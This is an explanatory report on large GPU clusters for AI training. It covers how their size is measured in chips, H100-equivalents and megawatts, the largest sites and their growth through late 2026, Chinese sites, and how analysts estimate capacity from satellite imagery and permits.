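# Siting and scale of large GPU clusters for training AI systems

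## What is a training cluster, and how is its size measured?

A training cluster is a set of AI chips that share a fast network and can therefore work together on one training run, the computation that produces a single AI model. The models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants take far more arithmetic to produce than one chip could do in a lifetime. Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, calculated that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to get through the work that went into Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. (Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Much of what outsiders know about the size of clusters comes from it.)

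The largest sites now hold hundreds of thousands of chips and can draw about a gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts (MW). That is enough to power about a million American homes, by the rule of thumb in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Few places can supply another gigawatt, so a cluster's size and location depend on each other. Some companies build where gas is plentiful or the grid has spare capacity. Tesla put its training chips at its car factory in Texas.

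These are private machines that a company builds for itself or to rent to an AI developer. Public supercomputers used to matter more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI systems and finds that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The paper estimates that its dataset includes only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the upward trend isn't in much doubt.

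### From chip to campus

The smallest unit is the chip. Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), processors that engineers first designed for video games and that are good at doing many multiplications at once. NVIDIA is the main supplier. People use "GPU cluster" loosely for any AI training cluster, even though Google trains on its own TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon on a chip called Trainium.

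A server is one computer, with several AI chips mounted next to ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and storage. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 GPUs, the chip that has become the industry's standard unit for measuring computing capacity. Servers go into racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 fits 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single rack. According to Epoch AI, such a rack uses over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for one in an ordinary data centre. Air can't carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips.

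The network turns racks into a cluster, and it has two levels. Inside an NVL72 rack, each GPU can exchange about 1.8 terabytes per second with the others. Links between racks are roughly a tenth as fast. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), two layers of switches join hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one "flat" network at the company's "Fairwater" sites, and the buildings have two storeys so that racks can sit above and below each other, which keeps the cables short.

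A campus is all the data-centre buildings of one owner or project at one location. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* reports that the company's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has three buildings with 1.2 million square feet under roof, on 315 acres. Microsoft runs that site as one cluster, but not every campus works this way. Epoch AI counts buildings as one "data center" if they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 km, whether or not they share a network. A gigawatt campus in its database may therefore not be a gigawatt training cluster.

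### Why the chips have to talk to each other all the time

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 13 of them just to store the weights. Developers therefore split the model across chips. They also split the training data, which accounts for most of the scale. In each step, groups of chips take different pieces of text, use the model to predict what comes next, and compute how every weight should change to improve the predictions. The groups then combine their changes so that they all start the next step with the same weights. In the standard method, every group must wait for the others' changes to arrive, so one slow link delays them all.

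*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that Meta wrote for this exchange because the usual methods ran into limits of speed and delay at that scale.

Serving a finished model to users, called inference, has different requirements from training. Replies must be quick, but each request is separate, so racks answering different people don't need to be connected. Researchers also use smaller runs, called experiments, to test ideas before committing a large cluster to them. The boundaries between these uses have blurred. Microsoft describes training as no longer a single job but a range of workloads, including pre-training on a huge body of text, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning (learning from scored attempts).

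All of these can run on the same chips. A site's size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the training runs it can host, and outsiders often don't know what share of a site a developer uses for any one run.

### Three measures of size

The simplest measure is the number of chips, which operators often announce. It is nearly useless for comparing clusters of different ages, because a 2026 chip does several times the work of a 2022 one.

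H100-equivalents (H100e) correct for this. They express a cluster's computing capacity as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Speed here means FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of real numbers. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use it. H100e measures only peak speed and does not account for memory or network speed. A real run achieves some fraction of that peak, called its utilisation.

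The third measure is electrical capacity in megawatts, which is the easiest to check from outside because utilities and permit offices use it. A megawatt figure can refer to either IT power, the capacity that servers, network and storage need, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility to IT power at full load is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Epoch AI also estimates that a site's actual consumption averages 60–80% of its capacity.

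Two sites can rank in opposite order depending on whether their size is measured in megawatts or H100e. In late 2026, Epoch AI credits Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, and Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. Amazon's site is larger by power but smaller by computing capacity because its Trainium chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the NVIDIA chips in Memphis.

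### From chips to megawatts

Take 100,000 H100s. NVIDIA rates the chip at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need 70 MW.

The rest of the server also needs power, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies GPU power by 1.82, a ratio taken from the DGX H100. According to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, that server draws at most 10.2 kW, of which its eight GPUs account for 5.6 kW. Seventy megawatts of GPU power therefore corresponds to about 127 MW of IT power, or about 153 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

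That standard rough estimate is probably a little low, because the 10.2 kilowatts cover only what is inside the server, and a cluster also has switches and storage outside it. For its data-centre estimates, Epoch AI multiplies by a further 1.14 to include them, which raises IT power to about 145 MW and facility power to 174 MW. If the operator is not one of the cloud giants and the peak PUE is 1.4, the same chips need 203 MW. Older estimates for the same cluster are higher again, because Pilz and colleagues used a factor of 2.03 where Epoch AI now uses 1.82. An estimate of 150 MW for 100,000 H100s could therefore be off by a third, even if the chip count is exactly right.

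### Reading a data sheet

Converting newer chips to H100e takes care because of how manufacturers quote speed. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice the number in the formula. The listed figure assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip skips multiplications by zero. This works only if the developer has made enough of the weights zero, and large training runs generally don't use it, so Epoch AI halves the figure.

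NVIDIA lists 20 petaFLOP/s (20 × 10¹⁵) for one GB200 "superchip", a package of one CPU and two GPUs. That is 10 petaFLOP/s per GPU, or 5 after halving for sparsity. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 petaFLOP/s makes each of these GPUs worth about 2.5 H100s.

Halving would be a mistake for Rubin, the generation after that, because NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaFLOP/s for 8-bit training and marks the number as "dense", meaning without sparsity.

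| GPU | Listed 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | Without sparsity | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.958 | 1.979 | 1 | 1 |
| Blackwell (half of a GB200) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

The last column applies the same arithmetic to the 16-bit speeds on the data sheets. This doesn't change the result for Blackwell, but it cuts the result for Rubin by more than half, so a Rubin cluster's H100e figure greatly overstates its capacity for 16-bit training. H100e figures also aren't directly comparable with the trend lines of Pilz and colleagues, who measure in 16-bit FLOP/s.

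Rubin also shows how much computing capacity can differ between clusters with the same power or number of chips. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100 MW installation, for a capacity of about 354,000 H100e. The same power would support 65,000 to 80,000 H100s, depending on whether it also has to cover cooling.

Chip names can also make a cluster's size ambiguous. "B200" is a single Blackwell GPU and "GB200" is the superchip with two of them, but people in the industry use "GB200" for both. TechSpot quotes Musk as saying that "110,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs are operational." That is about 278,000 H100e if he meant individual GPUs and 556,000 if he meant superchips. Epoch AI has found that such counts usually mean individual GPUs, and Musk's use of the word "GPUs" also suggests that reading. A site's power use can settle doubtful cases. At about 2 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, 110,000 GPUs would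 need about 225 MW, while 110,000 superchips would need about 450 MW.

### Operating, planned and announced

A figure in any of these units means little unless its status is clear. Operating capacity is what a site can draw today, planned capacity is under construction or has its permits, and announced capacity is only a stated aim. The industry uses much finer categories. *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions*, by Scollard for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, lists thirteen stages, from "disclosed" to "operational" or "cancelled", and counts a finished building as still under construction while engineers are testing it.

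The gap between these categories is large. Axios reported in February 2026 that the data firm Sightline Climate had found up to 11 GW of data-centre capacity that developers had promised for that year but showed no sign of building, compared with 5 GW under construction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) is more pessimistic. It predicts that half of all proposals above 100 MW will go ahead and half of those will reach their projected power, and concludes that about 25% of the planned power will ever be in use. This calculation seems to leave out projects that reach most of their projected power, so 25% may be too low, but many projects would have to come close to their targets for the headline totals to be realistic.

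Operating figures also go out of date. On 24 March 2026, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, had two buildings running, with 206 MW of IT power and about 255,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. Two more buildings looked complete but were not yet fully in operation. By late 2026 the campus had reached 824 MW, four times the March figure.

### What a gigawatt costs

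In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About $26 billion, or two thirds, goes to servers and networking, and the other $12 billion goes to land, buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, and labour. The total is lower per gigawatt of facility power, typically $30 billion, so it matters which kind of gigawatt a press release refers to.

The model uses the same price per watt for every chip and every year because the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. It leaves out local wages, tax breaks and negotiated discounts. Its results are still fairly close to an estimate made a different way. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of the first Colossus, with 200,000 H100-class chips, cost $7 billion, or $3.5 billion per 100,000 chips. The per-watt model gives $3.3 billion for 127 MW and $3.8 billion for 145 MW.

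## How large are the largest clusters, and how fast have they grown?

The largest known AI site in late 2026 is Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's database listed it at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) as of 23 November. Its owner, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI.

Its lead on power is only weeks old. On 6 November, the ranking in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had Amazon's New Carlisle campus first, with 1,037 MW to Colossus 2's 946. By 23 November the five largest sites were these:

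| Site | Chip owner | Users | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
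| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | mostly NVIDIA | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | mostly NVIDIA | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Cursor makes a coding tool. Meta is the only company here that both owns a site's chips and is their only user. The five sites have a combined 4.4 GW of IT power, more than a quarter of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites in the database. The other 94 average about 120 MW, so a gigawatt site is still rare.

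### How firm the ranking is

The table's order is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by only a factor of 1.2.

Abilene is the least certain entry. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts the last two from 1 November, because Building 8 looked about the same in March as Building 3 had seven months before it started up. That inference is reasonable, but Oracle gave no date. With six buildings, Abilene would have 764,000 H100e and drop to fifth place on both measures. Counting New Carlisle's two newest buildings also relies on a rule of thumb about how long Amazon takes to start up a building once the roof is on.

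The evidence for most of Colossus 2 is better, because SpaceX described it in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the filing as listing a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW, a second of 110,000 GB300s (a later version of Blackwell) with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. That makes 440,000 GPUs, or about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI added the remaining 360,000 or so in November. The 210 MW figure also confirms that Musk's 110,000 GB200s are individual GPUs, not superchips.

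SpaceX describes several clusters at Colossus 2, and three companies share the site. If the first two clusters work separately, each is a training cluster of about 278,000 H100e, a fifth of the site's total of 1,475,000, though SpaceX may well have connected them since. The site's total is an upper limit on the size of the world's largest training cluster, and nobody outside the companies involved can say how close any training run has come to it.

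### Why New Carlisle has more power than computing

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Trainium chips deliver less computing per watt. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at 300,000 H100e and 398 MW at that date. One Trainium2 is therefore worth about 0.6 H100s and needs about 0.8 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. A Blackwell GPU in Memphis is worth 2.5 H100s and needs about 2.2 kilowatts.

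Trainium2 provides 0.75 H100-equivalents per kilowatt and Blackwell provides 1.16. The H100 itself provides 0.7 to 0.8, depending on how much network and storage power is included. By this measure, Trainium2 is about as efficient as the H100, and Blackwell is about 50% more efficient.

Amazon, however, believes that packing in twice as many simpler chips gives it more computing power for the same electricity, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Epoch AI's numbers don't support this for peak 8-bit speed compared with Blackwell. New Carlisle has about 2.7 times as many chips per megawatt as Colossus 2 had at its opening, but each does only a quarter of the arithmetic. Amazon could still be right about real workloads, though there isn't enough public information to tell. H100e leaves out memory and network speed, and Amazon's chip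 designers developed Trainium2 together with engineers at Anthropic.

Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle in both power and computing capacity in June 2026, when it had 946 MW to New Carlisle's 910. By Epoch AI's estimate, two more buildings put New Carlisle back ahead on power in October, although Colossus 2 still had about a third more computing capacity. The two measures therefore ranked the sites differently for the few weeks until Colossus 2's next expansion.

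### The record since August 2024

Epoch AI has reconstructed which site had the most computing capacity at each date. The table adds Colossus 2's two latest expansions to that series.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion (Nebraska) | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (Memphis) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
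| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

Five companies have held the record for largest cluster in a little over two years. Some leads were very short. Prometheus was ahead for less than a month in early 2026 before Amazon opened five more buildings at New Carlisle. Campuses grow a few buildings at a time, so the record moves in jumps, and the lead often depends on which company finishes its electrical work first.

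Epoch AI fitted a curve to the series up to May 2026 and found that the largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 2's November figure is close to that trend. It is almost 15 times Colossus 1's capacity in September 2024, which also implies a doubling every seven months.

Power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI puts the largest site at 237 MW in August 2024 and finds that the record has since doubled every ten months, about 2.3-fold a year. Comparing only that site with Colossus 2 in November 2026 gives a doubling time closer to twelve months, so Epoch AI's estimate may slightly overstate the growth.

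### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, capacity per megawatt grows about 1.4-fold. The two Memphis sites are a check on this rate because one company built both with NVIDIA chips. Colossus 1 opened with 720 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Colossus 2 now has 1,180, an increase of about 1.3-fold a year.

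A change of chip can also change which cluster ranks as the largest. In August 2024, Google's Papillion site was the largest by both power and computing capacity, but it had only about 340 H100e per megawatt. Within weeks, Colossus 1 passed it in computing capacity with 139 MW of power, compared with Papillion's 237 MW.

Most of the growth in computing capacity comes from using more electricity. Chip improvements alone would have perhaps doubled the largest site's capacity in two years. To get the rest, companies had to find sites that could supply several times as much power as earlier ones.

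Both rates are rough. The fit for computing capacity uses only ten observations of the record, each with its own error. When Epoch AI randomly varied the estimates and refitted the curve a thousand times, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, which means doubling every five to ten months. At the slow end, computing capacity would grow no faster than power does in the main estimate. That seems unlikely, given how much chips have improved, but the gap between the two doubling times could be smaller or larger than three months. Epoch AI thinks its series probably misses at least one record-holder. In March 2026 its data covered about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, although it looked for the largest sites first.

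### From Summit to Colossus

The dataset of about 500 systems by Pilz and colleagues is still the best source for the years before 2024. It covers 2019 to early 2025 and includes systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They measured growth using the 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they started up.

The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Power doubled every year or slightly more slowly, and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year.

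In January 2019 the largest system was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 GPUs, needed 13 MW and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, with 200,000 GPUs, about 300 MW and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. It was more than 50 times as fast as Summit, for about 35 times the money. (The cost figures are loose. Pilz and colleagues think 90% of them are within a factor of three.)

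Companies' share of total performance doubled over the period because the performance of their leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. The largest public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

Pilz and colleagues found a doubling every nine months and Epoch AI's newer series shows one every seven, but most of that difference probably comes from what each study counted rather than from faster growth. Pilz and colleagues measured 16-bit speed and included public machines in their main figure, whereas Epoch AI's series uses 8-bit speed and includes only company sites. When Pilz and colleagues looked only at companies and used the fastest number format each chip supports, they found growth of 3.0-fold a year, well within the uncertainty around Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold.

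They also found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training runs, assuming a run achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed. Much of the capacity at a leading site has therefore been available for experiments, inference and other users, even during the biggest runs.

### What companies have announced

All the sizes so far are for operating capacity. Numbers in the news are often several times larger because they include planned and targeted capacity.

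Gulf News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* gives the size of Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana as 5 GW. Epoch AI, which counts a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, projects 1,632 MW of IT power there in 2028. That is about 2 GW with cooling, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2, so around 3 GW of Hyperion has only been announced. The operating capacity is probably zero, since Epoch AI expected in June that no chips would be running there by the start of December 2026.

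OpenAI's newest project is even larger. According to Gulf News, the company will lease a site in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant, that starts at 4.25 GW and could reach 8 GW. NVIDIA is backing it with a $105 billion financing commitment. Eight gigawatts is about two fifths of the combined facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Uptime Institute found that the power demand of giant data centres announced in 2025 was double that of 2024, but its analysts expect only a quarter of such power to come into use.

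Sites under construction can also have no capacity online. OpenAI and Oracle have a second campus about 20 km from the Abilene one, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed in July 2026 with 1,400 MW planned and 0 MW online. The first Abilene campus took 29 months to go from cleared land to its full 824 MW, if the estimate for its last two buildings is right.

Microsoft presented its Wisconsin campus as the world's most powerful AI data centre in September 2025, but Epoch AI finds no operating capacity there until spring 2026, when it reached about 450,000 H100e. In November 2026 the campus was not in the top five. It does have the largest planned capacity, with 2,263 MW of IT power due in 2028.

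Tracked plans also slip. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 it moved the date for Abilene's last two buildings from July to November. That month it also cut the final size of Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, after an industry expert explained that some of the buildings weren't for the AI cluster. In June it expected Prometheus to reach 1.0 million by the start of October, but in late November it lists the site at 770,000.

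### China

Chinese sites are about two years behind the American record. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, runs its own Ascend 910B and 910C chips at a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus had one operating building in June 2025 and three by August 2026, with 170 MW and 81,000 H100e. Google's Papillion site held the world record two years earlier with almost exactly that capacity.

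On 6 November, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The later estimate for Colossus 2, in Memphis, lowers that to between 5% and 6%. Colossus 2 has about seven times the power of Horinger and gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

The internet company Alibaba has a larger AI site than Horinger at Zhangbei. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, on nearly the same power as Horinger has now. A site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that serves TikTok's parent company ByteDance had 221 MW of IT power in December 2025. Even Alibaba's campus has only about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's coverage is weaker outside the United States, so it may have missed a larger Chinese site.

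A shortage of chips largely explains this. NVIDIA can't legally sell its most capable chips in China, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but it also expects NVIDIA's computing per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times.

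*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt of IT power would provide about 480,000 H100e, a third of Colossus 2's capacity. But it isn't clear how much of the site is running, and the clusters that Z.ai reportedly operates have on the order of 10,000 chips each, compared with 110,000 GPUs in each of the Memphis clusters.

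DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has similar plans for a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, which could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips there. It intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI's projection for the next Horinger building implies that a 950DT is worth about half an H100, so the whole order would be about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has today.

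## How can outsiders tell how large a cluster is?

Few companies publish the power or chip count of their sites, and the numbers they do publish often describe plans. Most of the figures in the last section are therefore outsiders' estimates, based on the sites' cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the machinery that removes it from the building is large and usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the machines, estimates how much heat they can remove, and converts that into megawatts and then into a number of chips. It also checks the result against any permits and company statements it can find.

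### Finding and recognising a site

The first lead is usually a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, and it may name only a county. After Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county on Google Earth and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching for one site can turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft one.

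From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, a big, pale building with a flat roof. A warehouse has only loading bays and trucks around its edges, while a data hall has cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. The backup generators, which usually burn diesel, are plain boxes in a row along the walls. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

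According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst needs images with pixels no larger than 50 centimetres to identify these features, and smaller than 30 centimetres to make out the small fans on some cooling units. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, but they are still good enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was completed.

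These signs vary between countries. For example, substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors. According to the Federation's study, it is also doubtful that anyone could reliably find large data centres from images alone, because the buildings are too generic. Images are most useful when someone already knows roughly where to look.

### Permits, tax deals and press releases

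Diesel generators pollute the air, so in the United States a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup power. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at full load, so the generators' total capacity gives a first estimate of the site's peak power. This method is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, because more of them have much less backup than they need to run at full load.

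Gas turbines need an air permit too. Applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Other useful documents include tax agreements, such as the one for a data centre that the developer Crusoe is building at Goodnight, Texas, and grid operators' lists of large new customers. Companies sometimes publish the numbers themselves, as Crusoe did when its 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of GPUs for the Stargate campus in Abilene.

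Permits show what a company intends to build, and images can show how much of it has been built. The Federation's study compared images with announcements from Khazna, an Emirati company that is building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also pushed back the opening. It first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, and six months later it promised only an initial phase by December 2026.

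### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products. The inputs are the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space that it takes up. The output is the amount of heat that one unit can remove. The next step is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting add to that of the servers. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

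One building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually assumes that a flow of three gallons per minute carries away one "cooling tower ton" of heat, or 4,396 watts. That gives 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

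However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists each building on the campus at only 79 MW of IT power, less than two fifths of the towers' modelled cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit confirms the cooling capacity estimated from the fans, but it can't be used to check the IT power estimated from that capacity. Spare towers or a margin for hot days may explain some of the gap. Applying the formula directly to these towers would overestimate the building's IT power more than twofold, so the analyst has to judge whether the cooling fits the rest of the site.

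An image can't show when a building starts operating. Epoch AI estimates that the first Omaha building started operating in April 2024 because, by then, its roof had been finished for six months and the equipment around it had looked complete for five.

### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. The difficulty is knowing which chips are inside. When no document or statement names them, Epoch AI uses its estimates of which companies own which chips and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

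The assumption has a large effect on the result. Epoch AI assigns the same 79 MW to all five existing and expected buildings at Omaha, but a very different amount of computing to each:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100e added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 |

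Epoch AI estimates that the fifth building has ten times the computing capacity of the first because it expects Google to fill the fifth with much newer chips. If Google had put the same mix of chips into Building 3 as into Building 2, Building 3's true capacity would be less than half the estimate, even if the power figure were exactly right.

When the owner has disclosed the type and number of chips, outsiders can instead use them to calculate the cluster's power in megawatts. Epoch AI trusts that result more than one based on counting fans, but it can rarely get the data.

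### How far off the estimates are

Counting fans doesn't reveal how fast they turn, and the specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had only another estimate to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data, so that range probably understates the model's error. It is safer to rely on Epoch AI's expectation that 80% of its estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that means a range of about 360 to 700 MW.

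Estimates of a cluster's power can differ considerably even at a well-documented site like the Abilene campus. Epoch AI has six sources for the campus's power, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The resulting estimates of one building's facility power range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For all eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment was air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water and remove much less heat for their size. This error was large enough for someone to notice, but one half as large might have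 been missed.

Colossus 2 was a good test of the method because analysts published their figures months before the owner did. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on 22 August 2025 and estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own satellite-based data on data centres. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers on 8 September and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX's 2026 share-sale filing listed 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW, very close to both estimates.

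Outsiders can also miss a site altogether. Epoch AI compares the chips at the sites it tracks with its estimate of all the AI chips sold, and on 3 December 2026 it put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Coverage was about 15% in November 2025, according to an Epoch AI statement in a 404 Media article reposted on Poliverso. (TechSpot mistakenly reported that 15% was the share missing.) By September 2026 coverage had reached 44%, with 86 sites. The missing sites probably include many below 100 MW. They probably also include older ones, because the database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024.

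### Did Colossus 2 reach a gigawatt in January 2026?

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operating. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reproduces the post: "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world. Upgrades to 1.5GW in April."

Epoch AI disputed Musk's claim two days later. It said the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May, because the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. ITC.ua gives the cooling capacity as about 350 MW. The site's first GPUs each needed roughly 2.2 kW of IT power. At that rate, 350 MW would cover about 160,000 GPUs, whereas 550,000 would need 1.2 GW.

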